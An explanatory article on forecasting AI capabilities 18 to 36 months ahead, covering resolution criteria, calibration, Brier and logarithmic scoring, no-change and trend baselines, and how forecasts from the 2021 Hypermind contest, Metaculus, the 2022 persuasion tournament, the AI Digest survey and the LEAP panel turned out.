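# Forecasting the capabilities of AI systems 18 to 36 months ahead: why such predictions have a poor track record

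## What a forecast two years ahead consists of, and how it is scored

AI capability forecasting is the practice of stating in advance what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, and how probable that is. AI researchers do it in surveys, company executives do it in interviews, statisticians do it by extending measured trends, and volunteers do it on websites such as Metaculus, which collects probabilities for open questions and scores them once the outcome is known. A forecast's lead time is the time between the day it is made and the day it is settled. Lead times of 18 to 36 months matter for AI because people draft laws and choose careers over such periods. The record at these lead times is mixed, and forecasters have made large errors both overestimating and underestimating progress. Those errors can be measured only if the forecasts can be scored, which is not true of many of the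 best-known predictions about AI.

### Turning a claim into a forecast

The claim "AI will be able to do office work by 2028" is hard to score because it doesn't specify how much office work. Someone who makes it in October 2026 can say two years later that it came true, almost whatever happens, since some AI systems already do some office work, and a critic can say it was wrong because probably no system will do all of it.

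The first step in repairing the claim is to choose a quantity. For example, an independent tester might keep a fixed set of 300 office tasks (matching two lists of invoices, answering a complaint, moving a meeting across four calendars) and publish the share that each AI system completes to the standard of a competent clerk. A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule is called a benchmark, and the quantity is the best score on it. In this invented example, the best score was 30% a year ago and is 40% today. "Able to" then needs a threshold, such as 60%. This choice is arbitrary, and a reader who takes office work to mean 95% of the tasks needs a different forecast. "By 2028" also needs an exact date. It could fairly mean by 1 January 2028, which is 15 months from October 2026, or by 31 December 2028, which is 27 months away.

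The resolution criteria are the written rules that determine which outcome occurred. They must specify whether a system counts if only its developer can use it, how many attempts it gets at each task, how much a run may cost, and what happens if the tester goes out of business or rewrites the tasks. The forecaster can then give a probability, such as a 30% chance that by 31 December 2028 the tester will have published a score of 60% or more, at one attempt per task, for a system that the public can buy. Alternatively, the forecaster can give a full probability distribution over the possible scores, which gives the probability of reaching any threshold.

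Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, point out that concrete resolution criteria narrow what is being forecast. They give the example of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. A forecasting platform has to replace AGI with a list of checkable feats, which are easier to achieve, so its dates are probably too early as dates for AGI. The same would hold for the 300 tasks, where a system may score 60% well before any office manager notices a difference.

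### Four targets

Much confusion about AI forecasts comes from mixing up four things that one might be predicting.

| Target | The office-work claim, restated |
|---|---|
| Benchmark score | The best system completes 60% of the tester's 300 tasks |
| Capability | Some system can get through a clerk's ordinary week when someone tries it on the real work |
| Deployment | One large firm in five lets AI systems handle its invoices |
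| Effect on society | Employment of clerks is 10% lower than in 2026 |

Sarma and colleagues separate capability, deployment and societal transformation as stages that may occur far apart in time. The benchmark score belongs in its own row because, as they also note, a benchmark can show performance on narrow tasks, while the broad abilities people care about may be hard to verify in a laboratory. Computer scientists mostly forecast when a capability will arrive and economists mostly forecast its effects, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

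Forecast dates can differ widely depending on the target. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the RAND review discusses, the median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and that they would have fully automated human labour by 2116. Deployment may account for some of that 69-year gap, but wording surely does too, because the review also reports that framing the same definition differently can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

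### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Sharpness is how narrow or decisive the forecasts are, whether or not they are right.

Suppose three forecasters each answer yes-or-no questions about AI from a set of 200, of which 60 turn out yes. The first says 30% every time, which is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which 60 those will be. The second says 90% on 50 of the questions, of which 45 turn out yes, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 turn out yes. She is just as well calibrated and far sharper. The third says 99% on 50 questions, of which only 35 turn out yes, so she is sharper still but badly calibrated.

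The same holds for forecasts of numbers. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) reports a simulation with 10,000 rounds. Each round drew a "state of the atmosphere" from a bell curve centred on zero, then an outcome from a bell curve centred on that state. An ideal forecaster knew the state. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time. Both were calibrated: their 90% intervals contained the outcome 90.0% and 90.7% of the time, respectively. But the ideal forecaster's intervals were 3.29 units wide, while the climatological forecaster's were 4.65. The paper also describes a forecaster who reads the state with its sign reversed. His intervals are as narrow as the ideal forecaster's, but a short calculation shows that his 90% intervals would contain the outcome only about 54% of the time.

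Gneiting and colleagues propose that forecasts should be as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. AI forecasters can easily fall short of this by giving a range so wide that it is safe but uninformative, such as "anything between stagnation and superintelligence", or by confidently naming a single year without evidence to support that precision.

### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

A scoring rule turns a probability and an outcome into a number. The obvious rule, which awards the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, is bad because it rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a fair die. Someone who correctly believes that a six has a probability of about 17% scores 0.72 on average by saying so and 0.80 by saying 5%.

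A rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if nothing else does as well. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, review the family. Two members of it do most of the work. Let $p$ be the stated probability of an event and let $y$ be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. Then

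$$\text{Brier score} = (p - y)^2, \qquad \text{logarithmic score} = -\ln(\text{probability given to the actual outcome}).$$

Both scores are penalties here, so lower is better. (Metaculus reverses the sign of the logarithmic score.) The Brier score is proper, as a short calculation shows. If the forecaster believes the probability is $q$ and states $p$, the expected penalty is $q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$, which equals $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The second term does not depend on $p$, and the first is smallest when $p = q$.

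| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Log, event happens | Log, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |

If the office benchmark reaches 60%, a forecaster who gave that outcome a 10% chance gets a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic penalty of 2.30. One who gave it a 30% chance gets 0.49 and 1.20. Their scores differ clearly even though both thought the event unlikely.

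The two rules differ most at the extremes. The Brier score can never exceed 1, while the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. If an event happens, having lowered its forecast probability from 1% to 0.1% raises the Brier score from 0.98 to just under 1 and the logarithmic penalty from 4.6 to 6.9. If the event does not happen, the same change reduces the logarithmic penalty by only 0.009. A forecaster who calls some AI feat nearly impossible therefore risks a much larger penalty under the logarithmic rule. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper rules can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, which is a good reason to choose the rule before the results come in. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting platform, uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic one, so their published figures cannot be compared directly.

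In the example of the 200 questions, the forecaster who always said 30% has an average Brier score of 0.21, and her sharper colleague has one of 0.09. Their calibration was the same, so the difference in their scores is due entirely to sharpness.

### Scoring a forecast of a number

When the forecast is a distribution, the scorer looks at where the outcome falls in it. Two forecasters might both put their median for the best score on the office benchmark at the end of 2028 at 50%. The confident one puts 80% of the probability on scores between 40% and 60%, while the cautious one spreads the same 80% from about 26% to 74%. (If their distributions are bell curves, these are the forecasters who give 10% and 30% to a score above 60%.) If the best score turns out to be 66%, it falls at the 98th percentile of the confident forecast and the 80th of the cautious one.

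Over many forecasts these percentiles should spread evenly, with a tenth of the outcomes in each tenth of the distributions. According to Gneiting and colleagues, outcomes pile up at both ends when the distributions were too narrow, pile up in the middle when they were too wide, and lean to one side when the forecasts were biased. Good forecasting requires an even spread, but an even spread can also hide errors that offset each other. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found an even spread across 69 resolved questions taken together, although benchmark progress came in above the forecasts and growth in computing power and publications came in below them.

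The logarithmic score also works for forecasts of a single figure, with the scorer using the height of the forecast curve at the outcome instead of a probability. At the actual outcome of 66, the confident forecaster's penalty is 5.08 and the cautious one's is 4.22. If the outcome had been 50, the confident forecaster would have had the lower penalty, 2.97 against 3.87.

The main alternative is the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores at every possible threshold. Its advantage is that it has the same units as the quantity being forecast. With an outcome of 66, the confident forecaster scores 11.7 percentage points and the cautious one 9.5, where lower is better. If a forecaster gives a single number with no spread, the score is the distance between that number and the outcome, so a forecast of exactly 50 would score 16 points.

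A score on a single question reveals little about a forecaster's skill, because a reckless forecast fairly often beats an honest one by luck. Metaculus warns its users that scores are informative only over many questions.

### The bar to clear

A score also means little without something to compare it with, because questions differ in difficulty. Anyone can get an excellent Brier score by predicting that a long list of outlandish things will not happen. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25, so beating that score shows very little skill. Two mechanical forecasts are more demanding baselines.

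The no-change baseline is the forecast that a quantity will stay where it is. For the office benchmark it gives 40%. This baseline is often a serious competitor. *Forecasting Commencing Enrolments Under Data Sparsity* (2026), which deals with university admissions, explains that no elaborate method can systematically beat it if the quantity moves like a random walk, and that simple rules hold up well when data are few and the underlying process shifts. Gneiting and colleagues tested the no-change baseline on 5,136 two-hour-ahead forecasts of wind speed at a wind farm. With a spread taken from its own 19 latest errors, it scored 1.20 metres per second on the continuous ranked probability score. A specialised model that also used data from weather towers elsewhere in the region reduced this to 0.97, an improvement of about a fifth.

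The trend baseline is the forecast that a quantity will keep changing at its recent rate. The office benchmark rose 10 points in the past year to 40%, and the forecast date is two and a quarter years away, so the trend baseline gives 62.5%. If the outcome is 66%, the no-change baseline misses by 26 points and the trend baseline by 3.5. Both human forecasters, with scores of 11.7 and 9.5, beat the no-change baseline but lose to the trend baseline. If progress had stalled at 42%, the no-change baseline would have beaten both forecasters and the trend baseline.

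For AI benchmarks the trend looks like the harder of the two to beat, at least over short spans. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared methods for predicting language models' scores one period ahead. Carrying the latest score forward cut the average error by about a third at yearly steps, relative to using the historical average, and at monthly steps every method that modelled the trajectory improved on that again. Human forecasters have not always cleared even these bars: individual participants in a large 2022 tournament failed to beat either baseline, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

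Unlike the no-change baseline, the trend baseline requires the forecaster to choose a period of history and a scale. On a percentage scale, a rising straight line eventually passes 100. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) avoids this problem by placing many benchmarks on one common scale of capability. Models had been gaining 0.55 units a year on that scale, so extending the line from October 2025 to October 2028 adds 1.65 units. The paper calls this forecast naive because it leaves out what drives the trend, and those drivers might weaken, or strengthen if AI systems speed up AI research.

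### Why 18 to 36 months

When someone makes a forecast a few months ahead, most of the systems that will determine whether it is right are probably already on sale or in training, which is not the case for a forecast two years ahead. Sarma and colleagues record that between 17 November and 11 December 2025 four companies (xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI) each released a major new frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models of its date, and that each briefly led on benchmarks before the next overtook it. Anthropic followed its November model, Claude Opus 4.5, with Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, 73 days later. At that rate, one company would release about ten models in two years. Version numbers are only a loose guide to how much changes between models, but a forecaster in October 2026 can name few of the systems that will matter in October 2028, and may not know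 the methods behind them either. Sarma and colleagues also find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, with the best scores too near the ceiling to tell models apart, so a benchmark chosen to score the forecast may no longer be useful by then.

Many plans can't wait longer than about two or three years. A master's degree begun this autumn ends in 2028. A law that a parliament starts drafting now may take effect around then, and a hospital or ministry that budgets for new software now will be using it by then. These people need forecasts for that period, because one for next spring comes too late to change their plans and one for 2045 doesn't help them decide.

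It is not clear that forecasts at this range are less accurate than shorter ones. Prieto found no strong evidence that accuracy on the Metaculus questions was worse at about two years than at under one. That finding may not apply today, because the questions predate the present pace of releases and most came due before or soon after ChatGPT appeared.

Forecasters certainly learn more slowly when each forecast takes two years to settle. Someone who had made a two-year forecast every October since 2022 would by now have seen only three settled, those of 2022, 2023 and 2024. The periods these forecasts cover overlap, so one surprise in 2024 could have made two of them wrong.

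## How forecasts of test scores turned out, 2021 to 2026

Forecasts of benchmark scores are the easiest AI forecasts to check, because a developer or tester publishes a number, which leaves little room for dispute. Most of the scored forecasts come from five exercises: a contest that a university professor set up in 2021, a tournament on Metaculus, a larger tournament in 2022, a survey about the year 2025, and a panel of experts that began in 2025. Forecasters mostly underestimated progress on benchmarks, sometimes by a wide margin. Respondents to the survey about 2025 came close, but they were forecasting only about a year ahead.

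### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, launched a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Participants forecast the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Each question carried $5,000 in prizes. Entries closed at the end of September, nine months before the first of those dates.

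Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH consists of problems from contests for strong high-school students, and the computer-science undergraduates who tried a sample scored between 40% and 90%. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and random guessing scores 25%. The other two tested vision. In adversarial CIFAR-10, a system has to recognise small pictures altered to fool it, and in Something Something v2, it has to recognise actions in short videos.

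The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it rose to 50.3%. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, notes that the forecasters had considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the actual score of 67.5% was also far out in the tail of their distribution. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on the videos and somewhat slower on the altered pictures.

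Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution participants could enter on some questions. That might explain the miss on MMLU but hardly explains the miss on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a forecast with no such limit. Its members gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50% in 2026, and a model passed 50% in June 2022.

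The contest's later dates matter more for forecasts two years ahead. Participants expected a score of 52% on MATH by June 2025. Steinhardt thought this surprisingly high at the time, and wasn't sure his own range would have included 50%. Because a record score cannot fall, the participants' forecast for June 2023 must have been between 12.7% and 52%. The actual record on that date was 69.6%. Their forecasts were therefore at least 17 points too low for both June 2023, 21 months ahead, and June 2024, 33 months ahead.

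Forecasters did better in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt registered his own probability distributions for the June 2023 scores. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result, 86.4%, at his 66th. The Metaculus crowd did about as well. Hypermind's participants had a reasonable range for MATH, but their median for MMLU was 72.5% in July 2022, and the result again fell far outside their distribution. Most of the improvements Steinhardt had listed as reasons for his forecasts did arrive, though he had forgotten that bigger models would also train on more data.

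### The Metaculus tournament

In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned a set of AI questions with prize money from Metaculus. Lead times ranged from six months to more than six years, and between 25 and 100 people answered each question. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had settled. Benchmark scores were higher than forecast, while computing power and publication counts were lower.

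Overall accuracy was unimpressive. Prieto found that the tournament forecasts had an average logarithmic score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus. Higher scores are better, and a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the allowed range scores zero. About 30% of the tournament forecasts did no better than that. The tournament questions may have been harder than usual or attracted less effort.

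Overestimates also tended to be large. When a forecast was too high, the outcome fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th. For a calibrated forecaster, four times as many outcomes should fall between the 10th and 50th percentiles as below the 10th.

Prieto doubts these results show that AI improves faster than people expect on tests and matters less than they expect elsewhere, because some of the other measures have little to do with AI. One was the total computing power of the world's top 500 supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest lacked the graphics chips on which developers train AI models. Another was the number of papers posted in a half-year, which may depend mainly on when conferences set their deadlines. The underestimates on benchmarks are therefore better evidence about AI than the overestimates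 on the other measures. He found no bias in either direction in a smaller set of Metaculus questions from late 2019 and early 2020, 34 of which had settled.

### The persuasion tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, generalists selected for their high accuracy in earlier tournaments. They forecast in four stages and earned rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved others' forecasts. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

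Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had settled by mid-2025. Four of these concerned AI benchmarks or competitions, and all four were forecast 18 to 36 months ahead. Three asked for the best scores in 2024 on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long passages. The fourth concerned a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance, and AI experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, across the four questions, superforecasters gave the actual outcome an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

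For the three test scores, these averages seem to be the chance that each group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one. A calibrated forecaster would average 50% on that measure. The experts gave 21.4% for MATH, 25% for MMLU and 43.5% for QuALITY, so the outcomes fell at about the 79th, 75th and 57th percentiles of their forecasts. The experts leaned towards expecting slow progress, but a calibrated forecaster could have had similar results. The superforecasters did considerably worse, giving 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

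The superforecasters had started out even lower. In the first stage, around July 2022, they put the chance of a MATH score above 55% in 2024 at only 5%. A model had just reached 50%, but many of the superforecasters had apparently not heard about it.

*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the institute's full report, found that the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Participants also sometimes overestimated technological progress. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would be capturing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

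### A survey that came close

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, surveyed 421 people about the state of AI on 31 December 2025. Respondents came mainly through its newsletter and social media (AI Digest, *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, 2025). Five questions concerned benchmarks. RE-Bench contains seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, on which a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software faults for a model to fix, Cybench of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, and OSWorld of everyday computer jobs such as duplicating slides. FrontierMath contains several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems.

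Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, scored the answers. The median forecast was almost exactly right for RE-Bench and FrontierMath. It was 7 points too high for SWE-bench Verified, about 13 too low for OSWorld and 20 too low for Cybench.

Part of the success on FrontierMath was luck. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model (a language model trained to work through a problem at length before answering). It raised the best reported FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was roughly 30 points below the eventual score of 40.7% among people who answered before the announcement, and roughly 10 points above it among those who answered afterwards. The combined median of 40% was close to the result because the two groups' errors offset each other.

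Forecasts for Cybench were too low partly because AI Digest told respondents that the best score so far was 35%. It didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's earlier o1 model. Adding those 10 points to everyone's forecast would have halved the error. According to Epoch AI, some respondents also failed to extend the existing trend, and others thought companies would hesitate to publish high scores on a hacking test.

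Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, were too high. The best score in December 2024 was 62% under AI Digest's rules, which allowed only one attempt at each problem. Several respondents started from 72%, which o3 had reached with five attempts, and reasoned that benchmark scores tend to approach the maximum quickly from there.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. They gave 684 usable ranges across the five benchmarks, and 557 of these (81%) contained the outcome. That is very good calibration, although the share varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and the ranges are not independent tests because many people answered the same questions.

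The respondents were unusual in that half of them expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030. The results give only limited support to the suspicion that they were enthusiasts who happened to get the year of fast progress they hoped for. Respondents who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmark questions than those who expected them sooner, though the difference could easily be chance. On the survey's other questions, respondents underestimated AI companies' revenue and overestimated public concern.

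### Forecasts that events have already overtaken

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Its benchmark questions for the end of 2026 have not formally settled. But they are about the best score achieved by then, so some forecasts are already certain to be too low because scores have passed them.

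In November and December 2025, the panel forecast the best scores AI systems would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had expected.

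A reader's comment on the institute's post makes this less dramatic. The hard set had only 15 problems. At the time of the question, the four leading models had each solved one, three different problems in all, and GPT-5.2 then solved five. Each problem is worth 6.7 points, so luck matters. A model that solves such problems 14% of the time would get five or more out of 15 right about once in twenty tries, and the record is the best score among many models, which makes a lucky result more likely. But luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Benjamin Todd, 2026) puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%. If that was also on 15 problems, the model solved eight, which one with a 14% success rate would do less than once in 2,000 tries.

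Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. He forecast that the best score on FrontierMath would be 32% at the end of 2026, at most 16 months later, and reports that this was higher than most panellists' forecasts. The best score was about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The panel also forecast a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. Most panellists expected the best time horizon at 80% success to be three hours by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that a model reached this in April. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) lists near-term progress on time horizons among the questions in the panel's eighth survey, whose results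 appeared in June 2026. If the three-hour figure comes from that survey, panellists were forecasting well under a year ahead, and a model may have reached three hours around the time they answered. Their underestimate would then reflect out-of-date information more than poor foresight. The final figure may also be hard to establish, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update for METR, that the capabilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

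### The results by lead time

The table sorts the forecasts by lead time. For the 2022 tournament, it gives the probabilities superforecasters (S) and experts (E) assigned to the outcome, because the institute reported those results in that form.

| Lead time | 18–36 months? | Exercise | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably under 12 months | No | LEAP panel | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached by April 2026 |
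| 9 months | No | 2021 contest, Hypermind forecasters | MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| 9 months | No | 2021 contest | MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| 9 months | No | 2021 contest | Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |
| 9 months | No | 2021 contest | Something Something v2, June 2022 | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| 11 months | No | Contest's second year, Hypermind forecasters | MMLU, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
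| 11–13 months | No | AI Digest survey, 421 respondents | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| 11–13 months | No | AI Digest survey | SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| 11–13 months | No | AI Digest survey | Cybench | 62% | 82% |
| 11–13 months | No | AI Digest survey | OSWorld | 60% | 72.6% |
| 11–13 months | No | AI Digest survey | FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| 12–13 months | No | LEAP panel, experts | LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% |
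| Up to 16 months | No | LEAP panel | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Mostly under 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 21 months | Yes | 2021 contest | MATH, June 2023 | Between 12.7% and 52% | 69.6% |
| About 2 years | Yes | 2022 tournament, 169 participants | MATH, 2024 | S 9.3%, E 21.4% | Happened |
| About 2 years | Yes | 2022 tournament | MMLU, 2024 | S 7.2%, E 25% | Happened |
| About 2 years | Yes | 2022 tournament | QuALITY, 2024 | S 20.1%, E 43.5% | Happened |
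| 33 months | Yes | 2022 tournament | Olympiad gold by 2025 | S 2.3%, E 8.6% | Happened |
| 6 months to over 6 years | Some | Metaculus tournament, 25–100 people per question | 69 questions of several kinds | Varied | Benchmarks higher, computing and publications lower |

Only five of the individual forecasts were made 18 to 36 months ahead, and two of those were about MATH. All five were too low. They were all made before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, when far fewer forecasters followed language models closely. The good results from the 2025 survey can't show that people have learned to forecast two years ahead, because respondents only had to forecast about one. Some informal forecasts that Todd made in March 2025 for the end of 2026 also fall in the 18-to-36-month range. By his own count, about three were on track and three or four underestimated progress.

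### Few independent surprises

Many of the misses have the same cause, because a forecaster who underestimates language models will do so on every question that depends on them. Counting the misses therefore makes the case that the record is poor look stronger than it is.

The MATH result of June 2022 is the clearest example. Cotra points out that it came from one paper, on Google's Minerva model, which appeared on 29 June, a day before the deadline. Until then the best published score was about 7%. If Google had published two days later, the same forecast of 12.7% would have been recorded as nearly 6 points too high and would have scored far better.

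An accident of publication timing like this matters less when the lead time is longer. By June 2023 Minerva had been public for a year and a different model held the record, so the 21-month forecast was too low regardless of the exact day any result was published. But the accident makes the most famous miss in AI forecasting weak evidence of how wrong forecasters were at nine months.

The four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament overlap. Three of them test mathematics or exam knowledge, and the same general improvement in language models raised all four. If they were independent, Fisher's method, a standard way of combining probabilities, gives the chance that a calibrated forecaster would be this surprised as about 0.8% for the superforecasters and 13% for the experts. If they are really a single surprise, the chance is closer to the average probability, about one in ten for the superforecasters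 and one in four for the experts. The superforecasters were probably too pessimistic about AI progress, but the evidence that the experts were is thin.

The LEAP misses probably share a cause as well. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and his own forecasts often fell halfway between the faster trend and the slower one. The faster trend continued and raised scores in both programming and mathematics, so a panellist who underestimated it would have been too low on both.

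Grouped in this way, the large underestimates amount to perhaps two surprises: the jump in language models' capabilities in 2022 and 2023, and the continued fast pace of 2025 and 2026. Both went in the same direction, but that would happen half the time by chance if either direction were equally likely. The two surprises show that forecasters' ranges have been too narrow at the top, but not that the next surprise will also be on the fast side.

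### Which questions people ask, and when they settle

People who write forecasting questions tend to choose benchmarks on which current models do badly, because a test that models already pass leaves nothing to forecast. They also choose well-known benchmarks, which are the ones AI companies work hardest on. Epoch AI notes that some people's jobs consist of raising scores on SWE-bench Verified. A list of such benchmarks will show faster progress than a random sample of the things one might want an AI system to do. The 2021 contest also included a less popular benchmark, which tested robustness to altered pictures, and the forecasts for it were too high.

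This selection limits what a reader can infer from the forecasters' errors. Someone who learns that forecasters underestimated progress on MATH should expect them to underestimate progress on the next prominent mathematics test, but this is little evidence about whether they will underestimate a robot's ability to clean a kitchen. The selection does not excuse the forecasters, because they knew which benchmarks they were being asked about and could have allowed for the attention these would get.

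Scoring forecasts before they are due creates a subtler bias. If a forecast is for the best score by the end of 2026, a high score can show at any time that it was too low, but nobody can confirm that it was too high until the year ends. Anyone who checks the forecasts in October 2026, as Todd does, will therefore find many confirmed underestimates and hardly any confirmed overestimates, even if the forecasters were unbiased. Forecasts of when something will happen have the same problem. A gold medal in July 2025 settled the Olympiad question at once, but if people wrongly expected some other feat by 2030, their mistake can't be confirmed until then.

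One can correct for this by waiting, or by comparing each forecast with the score that steady progress would have produced by now. LEAP's misses are so large that correcting for it makes little difference. The best FrontierMath score was 94% in September, and it will not fall to the 32% forecast for December.

### Errors in both directions

Forecasters have also overestimated progress, although the clearest cases are less well known. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Respondents who had seen o3 were about 10 points too high on FrontierMath, apparently because they inferred too much from one sudden jump. An Epoch AI analyst made the same mistake. In May 2025 he expected the FrontierMath score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and considered even 75% a reasonable guess.

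The direction of the errors also varied by field in a 2016 survey of machine-learning experts that Cotra describes. Progress was slower than the experts expected in game-playing and robotics, and faster in language and programming. For example, they expected AI systems to write simple sorting programs in about 2026, but the systems could do so in 2021.

Forecasts of extremely rapid progress have also been wrong, in their case by being too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, estimates that the quantities *AI 2027* predicted have moved at about 65% of the forecast pace, a figure they later revised to about 75%. These predictions were too fast during the same months in which LEAP's were too slow, so whether forecasters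 underestimate AI depends on which forecasters one means.

Whether a forecast was too high or too low also depends on what it was predicting. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares time horizons with data on how AI systems perform inside AI companies. He finds that, at 80% success, they complete tasks that take people about nine minutes at Google and, after some adjustments of his own, about 16 minutes at OpenAI. Claude Mythos Preview's measured time horizon at the same success rate was about four hours. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the exact problem would often be much quicker. If Naam is right, someone could have underestimated benchmark progress and still overestimated what AI systems would do in an ordinary working day.

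On prominent benchmarks in language, mathematics and programming, though, the underestimates have been much larger than the overestimates. Forecasts were too low by 38 percentage points for MATH in 2022 and by at least 60 for FrontierMath in 2026, while the median forecaster's largest overestimate in any of these exercises was the 7 points on SWE-bench Verified. Percentage points exaggerate the contrast a little, because a forecast near zero can be too low by much more than it can be too high. Still, raising every benchmark forecast since 2021 moderately would have made them more accurate overall.

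### The comparison with simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute's finding that individuals beat neither simple baseline is less damaging than it sounds, because it covers all 38 settled questions from the 2022 tournament, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and a simple rule is hard to beat on such questions. The institute itself gives this as part of the explanation.

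The result also applies to individual participants. The median of their forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's forecast, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change baseline and no evidence that it beat the trend baseline.

On AI benchmarks, the no-change baseline did much worse than people. In the 2021 contest, the baseline for MATH in June 2022 was 6.9%, which missed by 43 points, while the forecasters missed by 38. For MMLU, the baseline was about 44%, which missed by more than 23 points, while the forecasters missed by 10. Across the four AI Digest questions with percentage scores, the median respondent missed by 10 points on average, while repeating the scores available when the survey opened would have missed by 40. Even on LiveCodeBench Pro, the experts' poor forecast of 14% was closer to the outcome than the best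 models' score at the time, 7%.

The trend baseline is harder to assess because several of these benchmarks were too new to have much of a trend. The best score on MATH was about 7% when the benchmark appeared in January 2021 and was still about 7% in August, so extending that line would have meant predicting no progress. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had warned that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. The Hypermind forecasters predicted more progress than the data then available suggested, but still far too little.

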